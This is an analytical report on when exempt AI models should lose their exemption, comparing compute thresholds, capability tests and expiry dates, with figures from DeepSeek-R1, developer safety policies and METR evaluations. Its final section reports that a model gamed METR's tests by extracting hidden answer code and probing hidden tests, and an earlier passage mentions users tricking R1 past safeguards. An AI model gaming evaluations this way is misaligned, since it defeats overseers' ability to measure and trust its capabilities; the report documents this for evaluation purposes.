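The best-known argument for the filter comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. It compares compute, capability and risk by how close each is to harm. Compute is an imperfect guide to capability, and capability is an imperfect guide to risk, because risk also depends on how many malicious people can use a model and how well society has prepared. Compute is therefore two steps away from harm, but a developer can measure it easily and forecast it early.

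They conclude that compute should be used only to pick out models for closer scrutiny and some precautions, such as tighter security, and that capability should be the main trigger for deciding whether a developer needs further safety measures before it goes ahead. Ideally an estimate of risk would decide, but Koessler and colleagues think such estimates are still too unreliable. They would instead use limits on risk to help set the capability thresholds. For exempt models, a regulator could decide how much extra risk of an event such as a successful attack on a power grid is acceptable, then work out what gain in hacking ability would exceed it. That would be a better basis for a threshold than a round number.

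They were writing about companies' decisions to train or release models, and their argument doesn't automatically apply to exemptions. Ending an exemption sends a model into a licensing process, which would include tests, rather than banning it. If that process were light, a compute trigger that ended the exemption directly would already be the kind of filter they recommend. They praise the EU for using its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold mainly in this way, although crossing it brings fairly heavy duties. But if the full licence took months and held up updates in the meantime, the compute threshold would be used for a decision they consider it too crude to settle. In that case, crossing the threshold should lead to a test and not straight to the licence.

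Using compute as a filter has since become conventional. In early 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) described compute as the common initial metric for choosing which models need more oversight. California's SB 53 also filters by compute. Above its compute threshold, it requires large developers to define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, in a clause quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The US executive order of June 2026 is an exception because it starts from a classified capability benchmark and has no compute filter.

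More of the doubt now concerns the capability test. Raman and colleagues argue that thresholds based on advanced misuse, such as help with weapons, neglect harms like discrimination and misinformation, and they advise regulators to leave a margin of safety. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said the judgment was more subjective than it would like. The filter only determines which models are tested, so it can't make up for an inconclusive test.

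### How developers decide when to re-test

Large developers already face a similar problem when they decide which changes to a model justify a full round of safety tests. By METR's count, nine of twelve developers' safety policies specify how often the developer will test. These policies are voluntary, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

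Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold rise in "effective compute" and also every three months, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A revision in October 2024 kept the fourfold figure and lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still had both figures. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it met at least one of two conditions:

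- It was at least four times higher in effective compute, measured with automated tests in areas relevant to risk, than the last model to go through a comprehensive assessment.
- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

An Anthropic officer could also order an assessment at any time. If the assessment couldn't show that the model was safely below a capability threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it.

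Effective compute is closer to a capability measure than its name suggests. A fourfold rise means that a model performs as well as its predecessor would have with four times the training compute. If the predecessor was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new model has to match what that model would have achieved with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If better methods have doubled the value of each operation, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough. Without better methods, the developer would have to add 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine times what the EU's one-third rule allows outsiders to add. The fourfold figure was a wide interval, and it mostly concerned pre-training.

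The six-month condition covered fine-tuning, better prompts and new scaffolds. Anthropic measured it in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. This is crude, but it accounts for changes that a FLOP count would miss.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the three-month interval had led teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. The company had finished one round three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. When Anthropic lengthened the interval in 2024, it promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argues that a commitment to a full assessment at least every six months would have been stronger.

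Google DeepMind set similar intervals in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, which aimed for tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponded to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. It also planned to make its warning tests easy enough that a model would pass them a full interval before reaching a dangerous level. If the interval estimate was right, a model could then not become dangerous between two rounds of testing. Anthropic's first policy had a similar sixfold buffer, but the company dropped it in the 2024 revision because testers couldn't yet predict such margins with confidence.

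Neither company's 2026 policy contains a compute multiple. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes an analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A large improvement to an old model therefore wouldn't require an analysis if newer analysed models were still more capable, though the regular report would cover it. A licensing regime that borrowed this wording would need to change it to compare each exempt model with its own baseline.

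Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. A later version needs another one if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if the increase could materially undermine the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. After a post-training run, Google DeepMind checks various versions for a change in capability, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and modality. It may add a light version of its warning tests. Because the check follows a training run, it isn't clear that a new scaffold alone would prompt one.

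Both companies have therefore replaced numerical triggers with their own judgment. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. A regulator could hardly use "significantly more capable" as a legal test without defining it. The older rules are probably the better model for a statute. Under them, either a compute-like measure or the passage of time could trigger a full test, and the decision depended on the result. An unnecessary test took some staff time, so the companies could test often, but an unnecessary full licence would be a much greater burden.

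### Five changes under each rule

The table compares five changes to an exempt model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each starting from the original model. The compute trigger fires when added training compute exceeds one third of the original amount, or about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The capability trigger fires when the model's gain, the sum of its improvements across the four broad ability domains, is 1.0 or more. The filter appears twice, with thresholds of one third and 1%. "Ends" means that the model loses its exemption.

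| Change | Compute alone | Capability alone | Both required | Either one | Filter at one third | Filter at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 40% more compute, gain 0.3 | Ends | Stays | Stays | Ends | Stays after a test | Stays after a test |
| (b) 5% more compute, gain 1.5 | Stays | Ends | Stays | Ends | Stays, no test | Ends |
| (c) New scaffold, no training, system gain 1.2 | Stays | Ends | Stays | Ends | Stays, no test | Stays, no test |
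| (d) Changed architecture, identical outputs | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays, no test | Stays, no test |
| (e) Six updates, each 6% compute and gain 0.25, judged one at a time | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays, no test | Stays after six tests |
| (e) The same six updates, counted cumulatively | Ends at the sixth | Ends at the fourth | Ends at the sixth | Ends at the fourth | Ends at the sixth | Ends at the fourth |

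Cumulative counting makes no difference in (a) to (d), because each is a single change. In (e), it changes the verdict under every rule. Added compute is 30% after five updates and 36% after six, and the gain reaches 1.0 after four. Without cumulative counting, a model that has gained 1.5 keeps its exemption under all six rules, and the 1% filter also triggers six useless tests.

Requiring both conditions gives the same results as the filter at one third. The two rules always match when their thresholds are equal, because under either one the exemption ends only if the change crosses both thresholds. The filter's advantage is that its threshold can be much lower, because crossing it only requires the developer to run a test. Lowering it from one third to 1% catches (b) and ends the exemption earlier in (e), with no false alarm on (a).

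No compute threshold, however low, catches case (c), where the model's gains come from scaffolds. The capability trigger catches it only if the rule counts those gains. A calendar condition like Anthropic's six months would eventually require the model to be tested.

Change (d) might happen when a developer merges the small extra matrices that LoRA trains into the main weights. If the input-based trigger listed architectural changes as well as compute, a rule that accepts either condition would end the exemption, which would be a false alarm. A filter would require only one test, which would find no new capability.

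The table favors capability tests because it lists the true gains, while real testers have only estimates. In (a), a developer that added 40% more compute and measured a gain of only 0.3 may have a harmless model, or its testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do. This uncertainty is the best argument for letting either condition end the exemption. Anyone confident in the tests would prefer the filter, but someone who isn't might want a very large addition of compute, perhaps a doubling, to end the exemption whatever the tests find.

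### A fixed expiry date

An expiry date guarantees a limit on how long a missed change can go unassessed, which no trigger can do. If an exemption runs for two years from 1 January and change (b) happens on 1 March of the first year, the model goes unassessed for 22 months at most. If dangerous updates come at random times during the two years, the average wait until expiry is one year.

The EU relies on a date alone for general-purpose models. This avoids nearly every measurement problem, since nobody has to count FLOP, store a baseline or argue about scaffolds. It also removes the incentive to build on an old model indefinitely to stay outside the rules, though developers may rush out large updates before the deadline.

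A fixed end date removes the exemption even from models that haven't changed. A hospital's four-year-old model loses it on the same day as one that has become far more dangerous. The hospital model's developer then has to pay for a full licence or withdraw the model, and many developers would probably withdraw theirs. Every harmless model still in use on that date is therefore a false alarm. A longer exemption causes fewer false alarms, because developers will have retired more old models before it ends, but it also leaves models that have become dangerous exempt for longer.

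Legislatures can also postpone dates, as the EU did for high-risk systems in July 2026, before the original cut-off. A date two years away is therefore somewhat less certain than it looks, and if it were postponed, a regime with no other trigger would have nothing in place to end the exemption.

A gentler version would use the date to require a test. Every six or twelve months, each exempt model would take a capability test in its current scaffold, and a model with no significant gain since the baseline would keep its exemption until the next test. The hospital's model would pass each time. The model with change (c) would lose its exemption at the next test. This is less simple than an absolute deadline, because someone has to run the tests, but it avoids most of the false alarms.

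### Whether a combined rule costs twice as much

One objection to using both triggers is that developers would have to keep compute records and pay for evaluations, and their lawyers could dispute two thresholds instead of one.

A rule that ends the exemption when either condition is met costs about as much as a capability trigger plus the compute accounting, because every update that stays below the compute threshold still needs a capability test.

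It isn't true of the filter. Suppose a developer makes 30 updates a year to an exempt model. Working out the compute takes one working day per update and a full test takes 20, roughly in line with Anthropic's aim in 2025 of finishing its assessments within about a month. If 6 of the 30 updates cross the filter:

| Rule | Working days per year |
|---|---|
| Compute alone | 30 × 1 = 30 |
| Capability alone | 30 × 20 = 600 |
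| Filter, then test | 30 × 1 + 6 × 20 = 150 |

Testing only the updates that cross the compute threshold costs five times as much as counting compute alone and a quarter as much as testing every update. It remains cheaper than testing every update unless nearly all of them cross the threshold, because only then would the accounting cost as much as the tests it avoids. The developer can also book the testers before training starts.

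The more serious problem is that the filter, like any compute threshold, misses capability gains that take little compute. In the table, the filter at one third costs little partly because it never tests (b) or (c), the two single changes that matter most. Some of the savings would have to be spent on cheap automated tests of every update and every new scaffold, with a full test whenever the score jumps. Anthropic's old preliminary assessment and Google DeepMind's current check both work roughly like this. How low the compute threshold has to be and how much the extra tests would add to the cost both depend on how often a small amount of training produces a large gain in capability.

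## Whether added compute predicts added capability

Compute became the usual proxy for capability because of scaling laws. Researchers trained one model design at many sizes and found that the models improved fairly smoothly as training compute rose. On that basis, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls training compute a good proxy for capability, but adds that the exact relation differs between families of models.

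Model families can differ greatly in how much compute they need to reach similar capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model V3 in 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on better chips and performed about the same or worse. The paper also mentions doubts about DeepSeek's figures. But this elevenfold gap matters little for a trigger, because a trigger compares a model with its own earlier version.

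The bigger problem is that scaling laws describe pre-training, where more compute means more of the same work, whereas post-training changes the data, the goal or both. In DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning, for example, the model writes 16 answers to each question and a program checks them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Suppose a model answers a training question 16 times, getting 4 answers right (reward 1) and 12 wrong (reward 0). The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The same amount of compute can therefore improve a model a lot or not at all,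 depending on what the model learned in pre-training.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two models built on V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the company combined reinforcement learning with training on examples of readable reasoning and ordinary writing.

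The hours and costs below come from Guo and colleagues and from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Both sources assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of V3's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 95.6% |
| V3 training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 | 4.3% |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
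| **V3 total** | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | 100% |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.6% |
| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |
| **R1 total** | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.3% |

One third of V3's total is about 929,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek could have repeated the whole R1 project six times before crossing a one-third threshold.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
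|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (US school mathematics competition) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school mathematics competition) | 43.2% | 78.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1134 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science questions) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions on format) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

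The gains are largest in the subjects that DeepSeek trained on. The company did little reinforcement learning on software repair, because checking each answer takes a long time, and R1's score on that task rose by only seven points. Mathematics scores are not dangerous in themselves, but Guo and colleagues warn that R1's better reasoning also makes its harmful answers more workable. They give the example of a user who tricks the model past its safeguards and gets a plan for making explosives.

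V3 is an imperfect baseline because DeepSeek had already used an R1-series model to improve its reasoning during post-training. A better comparison is R1-Zero at the start and end of its own training run, which raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% and used 3.6% as many GPU-hours as V3. Performance jumped at step 8,200 of 10,400, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer, so a developer extrapolating from the first three quarters of the run would have underestimated the result.

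### What the 5% leaves out

Neither total covers all of the model's development. V3's excludes earlier research and trial runs, and R1's excludes experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which DeepSeek ran on different chips. Including this work would raise both totals, so the ratio between them could rise or fall.

A trigger based on training compute would also count FLOP, and a GPU-hour of reinforcement learning uses fewer FLOP than a GPU-hour of pre-training. The research group Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time writing answers. If all of R1's hours were reinforcement learning, 5.3% of the GPU-hours would come to about 2.6% of the FLOP at the middle of each range, and to between 0.8% and 7% at the extremes.

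R1's share also depends on which training runs count. DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, not from R1-Zero's weights. A rule that counted only the training that produced R1's final weights would exclude R1-Zero's 101,000 hours and lower R1's share to 1.7% or less. But R1-Zero was part of the research that made R1 possible, so a regulator could reasonably include it.

The two runs are also a small test of whether added compute predicts added capability, since the same company trained both from the same starting model. R1 used less than half as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero. It did about equally well on AIME, worse on the science questions (71.5% against R1-Zero's 75.8%) and far better in programming contests (a rating of 2029 against 1444). Ranking the two models by added compute would have put them in the wrong order on programming and missed the near-tie on AIME.

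### Gains measured in compute

Davidson and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They surveyed techniques for improving a finished model and wanted to compare gains on very different tests, so they converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced it. They call this the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it in four steps:

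1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer is a language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Pre-training took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹, or roughly 0.1% as much. On some tests of facts and arithmetic, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times as much training compute. Fine-tuning therefore improved its results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, a compute-equivalent gain of more than 20. On translation the gain was 1, meaning no improvement, although one of the tools was a translator.

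Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 on at least some tests, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Minerva used the most, about 10%. Google made it by training its language model PaLM further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On hard mathematics tests, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva scored higher than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

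A one-third rule implicitly treats 33% more compute as a significant change. If spent on pre-training, that is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.33. A gain of 5 would take 400% more pre-training compute, twelve times the threshold, yet none of the surveyed techniques would have crossed the one-third threshold.

There are good reasons to discount the individual figures. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' results, which may have come from tests that favored the technique. The techniques often helped with only a narrow range of tasks, whereas more pre-training helps with almost all tasks. The measure also becomes very large when extra pre-training barely helps with a task, even if the technique helps only a little. One estimate for Minerva was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues say that some of these numbers seem implausible. Asking models to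 reason step by step also produced smaller gains when they checked it on newer models.

The published figures aren't enough to calculate a compute-equivalent gain for R1, because that would require larger versions of V3 for comparison. But R1's improvement is harder to criticize as narrow, since it covered mathematics, programming and science.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The survey's example is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fine-tuning used about 2.5% of Orca's original training compute and improved the model about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, though the estimate of that improvement depends on a guess at how much compute was used to train GPT-3.5.

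DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, which have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It fine-tuned each on about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, in two or three passes, for a total of at most 13 billion tokens. V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens, so this fine-tuning would add less than 0.1% to the training compute of a base model pre-trained on a similar amount of text. Guo and colleagues report that the distilled models reason better than the ordinary post-trained versions of the same base models.

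The student needs so little compute because the heavy computation was already done in training the teacher. A FLOP count for the student could include the compute used to generate the examples, which was only 5,000 GPU-hours for R1. It would be strange to include the teacher's training as well, since one teacher can be used to train hundreds of students.

Davidson and colleagues point out that distillation can't improve the best existing models, because they have no stronger teacher. But exempt models get older, and after a year or two there will almost always be a stronger licensed model to teach them. Some distillation may happen by accident. DeepSeek found that V3's pre-training text, collected from the web, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Routinely updating an exempt model on recent web pages could therefore pass on a little of a newer model's ability.

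### Longer reasoning at the time of use

Models can also perform better without further training if they use more compute on each question. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME problems with one attempt at each, and 86.7% when it made 16 attempts at each and gave the most common answer.

An older, more extreme result comes from AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that generates many candidate programs and picks some to submit. Its 300-million-parameter version with a million candidates per problem outperformed a 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand candidates. Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain above 100, and a count of training compute would not include any of it.

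Training compute and the compute used to answer questions also work together. Reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to write much longer answers, so part of its gain comes from the compute it uses on each question. Epoch AI argues that this is typical, because the harder tasks that such training makes possible often need more steps, which take compute on every use. A small training run can therefore make a large amount of later compute useful. A test of an exempt model should specify how much reasoning the model may do, and give the old and new versions the same generous allowance.

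### When post-training is as large as pre-training

The 5% figure for R1 dates from January 2025, and some developers now use far more compute for post-training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than had been used to pre-train the base model. Cursor did 20 times as much reinforcement learning as before, on the same base. A one-third rule would easily have covered Composer 1.5.

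Digital Applied is a marketing firm, and its claim that post-training now exceeds pre-training at the leading laboratories goes well beyond this one disclosure. The amount of compute used to train Composer 1.5 also doesn't show how much more capable it became. But a company that uses this much compute presumably expects a substantial improvement, so very large post-training runs are probably rarely false alarms. This is a fair argument for keeping a high compute threshold as a backstop.

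According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and all the gains over those 18 months came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. If that is right, OpenAI could have turned an exempt GPT-4o into GPT-5 without a new pre-training run and, under the European Commission's guidelines, would apparently have kept the exemption.

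Whether a one-third rule with cumulative counting would have ended the exemption depends on how much compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and developers rarely publish that figure. Published figures for post-training compute range from 0.2% of pretraining compute for V3's own post-training to more than 100% for Composer 1.5, which is too wide a range to give a typical figure. Even as post-training grows, developers can still improve models with little compute. A developer can do one very large run that exceeds the one-third threshold and several distillations that don't.

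### An experiment that could settle it

Pacchiardi and colleagues outlined experiments, which they didn't run, to test whether facts about an update predict how far a model's capability profile moves. Besides compute, cost and data, they would record the "strength" of the change, such as the size of the update to the weights or the number of parameters it affects. Each could be an absolute amount or a share of the original. For one method of modification at a time, researchers would:

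1. choose the measures that describe the modification;
2. design experiments that vary them systematically;
3. apply the experiments to a set of models;
4. measure how far each model's capability profile moved;
5. if the measures predict the movement well enough, derive a threshold for them from the threshold for the profile.

Treating each method separately is important because methods differ in efficiency. LoRA, for example, takes less compute than updating every weight, so the same amount of compute may change a model differently under each method. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that regulators start with the few methods behind most modified models, such as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with LoRA, distillation, and storage at lower precision.

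The worked example tests quantization. Researchers would store models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B with 8, 6 and 4 bits per number, and check whether the number of bits predicts how much the profile changes. This is an easy place to start, but storing models with fewer bits mostly makes them worse, and the examples are small, old models. An experiment on changes that improve models would be more useful for licensing.

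Researchers could take one open model and add 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 33% to its training compute, using several methods and data sets at each level. If capability gains ranged as widely at 1% as at 33%, compute would be nearly useless as a predictor. If each level clearly produced larger gains than the one before, a compute threshold would have some basis.

### How often a one-third rule would misfire

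The published cases can be sorted by how much training compute they added. Prompts and scaffolds are left out because they add none. Davidson and colleagues estimated the percentages for the older techniques.

| Added compute | Documented changes | Rule at one third | Filter at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | Human checks on each step of mathematical reasoning (0.001%); web browsing (0.01%); programming puzzles that the model wrote itself (0.04%); a model that rates candidate answers (0.05%); distillation from R1 | Doesn't fire | No test |
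| 0.1% to 1% | Toolformer (0.1%); InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions (0.31%); AlphaCode's selection of answers (0.45%) | Doesn't fire | No test |
| 1% to 10% | Orca (2.5%); looking up stored text (at most 3.3%); R1 (5.3%); Minerva (10%) | Doesn't fire | Test |
| Over one third | Composer 1.5 (over 100%) | Fires | Test |

All twelve changes in the first three rows improved the model on at least one test, but none of them triggers the one-third rule. Only Composer 1.5 does, and there is no measured gain to judge the rule by in that case.

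All twelve cases were misses, but they don't establish an error rate, because the sample is small, it includes only cases with published figures, and researchers publish techniques that worked. Ten of the twelve date from 2023 or earlier and involve models much weaker than today's. Some would hardly worry a safety regulator. InstructGPT, for example, mainly became better at doing what users asked and showed no gain on many other language tests. The most relevant evidence is a single case, R1.

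The table contains no false alarms for a similar reason. Few people write papers about huge training runs that added little capability, so the published cases can't show how often the rule would end an exemption for a harmless refresh like Heron's April update.

They are more informative about where to set a filter. A 1% filter would trigger tests for at most four of the twelve changes, and R1 could fall below 1% on the lowest estimate of its FLOP. A 0.01% filter would catch all but one or two. But it would also catch Heron's February safety update, which added 0.02%, and the developer would have to test nearly everything it trained.

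## How reliably each trigger can be measured

A threshold such as 1% or one third is useful only if the developer and the regulator can tell whether an update exceeds it. For a compute trigger, they have to count operations. An annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines explains how developers can do this to check their models against the EU's thresholds.

### Two ways to count operations

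The first method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second (H) and the average share of that speed that the chips reached (U):

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose Heron's April update ran for 26 days, or about 2.25 million seconds, on 10,000 chips. If each chip had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and reached 40% of it, the update took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

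In the second method, the developer starts from the model and multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For many language models, this gives the rule 6 × parameters (P) × training tokens (D). If Heron has 300 billion parameters and April's text came to 5 trillion tokens, the answer is again 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer knows P exactly and can log D, so the second method is probably more precise for pre-training. But the simple formula holds only for dense models, in which every parameter helps process every token. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula overestimates their training compute.

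The hardware method works for any design, but it depends on U, the chips' utilization rate. Epoch AI assumes a range of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, so a million chip-hours of it on Heron's chips could amount to anywhere from 1.8 × 10²³ to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 0.4% to 1.6% of Heron's original total, so it would exceed a 1% filter at the high end of the range but not at the low end. The developer can narrow the range by logging how busy its chips were, but an outsider who knows only the chip-hours can't.

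The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. An error of that size matters little when classifying whole models, which often differ tenfold in compute. It matters more for a trigger defined as a share of the original model's compute, because both numbers in the fraction can be wrong. If a developer reports that a modification added 20%, the true share could be as low as 0.7/1.3 × 20% ≈ 11% or as high as 1.3/0.7 × 20% ≈ 37%, which would exceed a one-third trigger.

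The errors partly cancel if the developer made the same mistake in both counts. A regime could also have each developer file one figure for its exempt model at the start and use that figure from then on. Only the update's count could then be wrong, and April's share would lie between 14% and 26%.

### Which operations count

Larger disagreements come from deciding which compute to count. The annex uses two definitions. For ordinary general-purpose models, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. For models that have systemic risk or are being assessed for it, the annex counts nearly all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data (training examples written by a model).

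The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the 10. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6. If every sample has the same length, the cost for each token of that length is:

| What the rule counts | Operations per parameter |
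|---|---|
| Training on the 10 chosen samples | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Training, plus generating those 10 | 60 + 10 × 2 = 80 |
| Training, plus generating all 100 | 60 + 100 × 2 = 260 |

The choice of definition changes the total more than fourfold, far more than the 30% margin. The total also falls back to 60 if the synthetic data is publicly accessible. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate such data because the data may be indistinguishable from the rest of the public web.

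The annex excludes most failed work from a model's compute total, including failed experiments in generating synthetic data. It also excludes testing, exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it, and the training of a teacher model used for distillation. On this approach, DeepSeek could probably leave R1-Zero's training out of R1's total. The annex doesn't mention training that is discarded when a run goes wrong and the developer returns to an earlier saved copy. That training presumably doesn't count, because it didn't affect the final model's weights, but it used compute and a regulator might want to know about it.

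The Commission's rule for merged models, which counts the training of every parent, doesn't address parents with a common ancestor. Suppose Heron's developer makes two copies of the January model, gives each 9 × 10²³ FLOP of different training and averages the results. Counting every operation once gives 4.68 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the two parents' totals gives 9.18 × 10²⁵ because it counts Heron's original training twice. Counting once seems right, since the original training happened only once, but it requires knowing each parent's history, which someone who merges two downloaded models may not know.

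A regulator can settle all of these questions in advance by writing a longer list. Two engineers with the same list and logs should then reach about the same total.

### Telling two versions apart

Capability measurements have wider errors, as the intervals METR publishes with its time horizon estimates show. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) updated these estimates in January, using 228 tasks, mostly in software and research. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

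METR (2026) explained the calculation in March. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 320 and β = 1, a model would complete 67% of tasks that take a person 160 minutes, 50% of those that take 320 and 33% of those that take 640. METR gets the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task groups, tasks and the model's attempts, and recalculating h for each sample. The interval's width therefore mostly reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite.

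Suppose Opus 4.5 were exempt until its horizon doubled, and an updated version scored 640 minutes. That score lies inside the original's interval. If the new interval had the same proportions, it would run from about 340 to 1,460 minutes and overlap much of the old one. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, two independent measurements this uncertain would have to differ by a factor of about 2.8 before chance was an unlikely explanation, so they could easily fail to prove a real doubling.

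Running both versions on the same tasks should help. If the suite happens to contain many tasks that suit Opus 4.5, they probably suit its update too, so the luck raises both scores and largely drops out of the comparison. How much it helps depends on how closely the two errors move together:

| Correlation between the two errors | Smallest clear difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 2.1 times |
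| 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 1.4 times |

Nobody has published this correlation for an exempt model and its update, so the table shows only what pairing could achieve. There is some evidence that pairing works. When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran five unchanged models on both the old and new versions. OpenAI's o3 scored 94 minutes [49–171] on the old software and 78 [39–150] on the new. Those intervals overlap heavily, but when METR compared the results task by task, o3 did significantly better on the old software.

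Adding long tasks also makes the estimates more precise. The January suite has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, and the top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

Pairing can't settle which tasks the suite should contain. In March METR recalculated its results without the publicly available tasks. Most models' horizons moved by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a handful of AI research tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. A regulator comparing Opus 4.6 with its predecessor would find a large gain or a much smaller one depending on whether the suite included them.

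### How testers run the test

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three different results. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its standard agent scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
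|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

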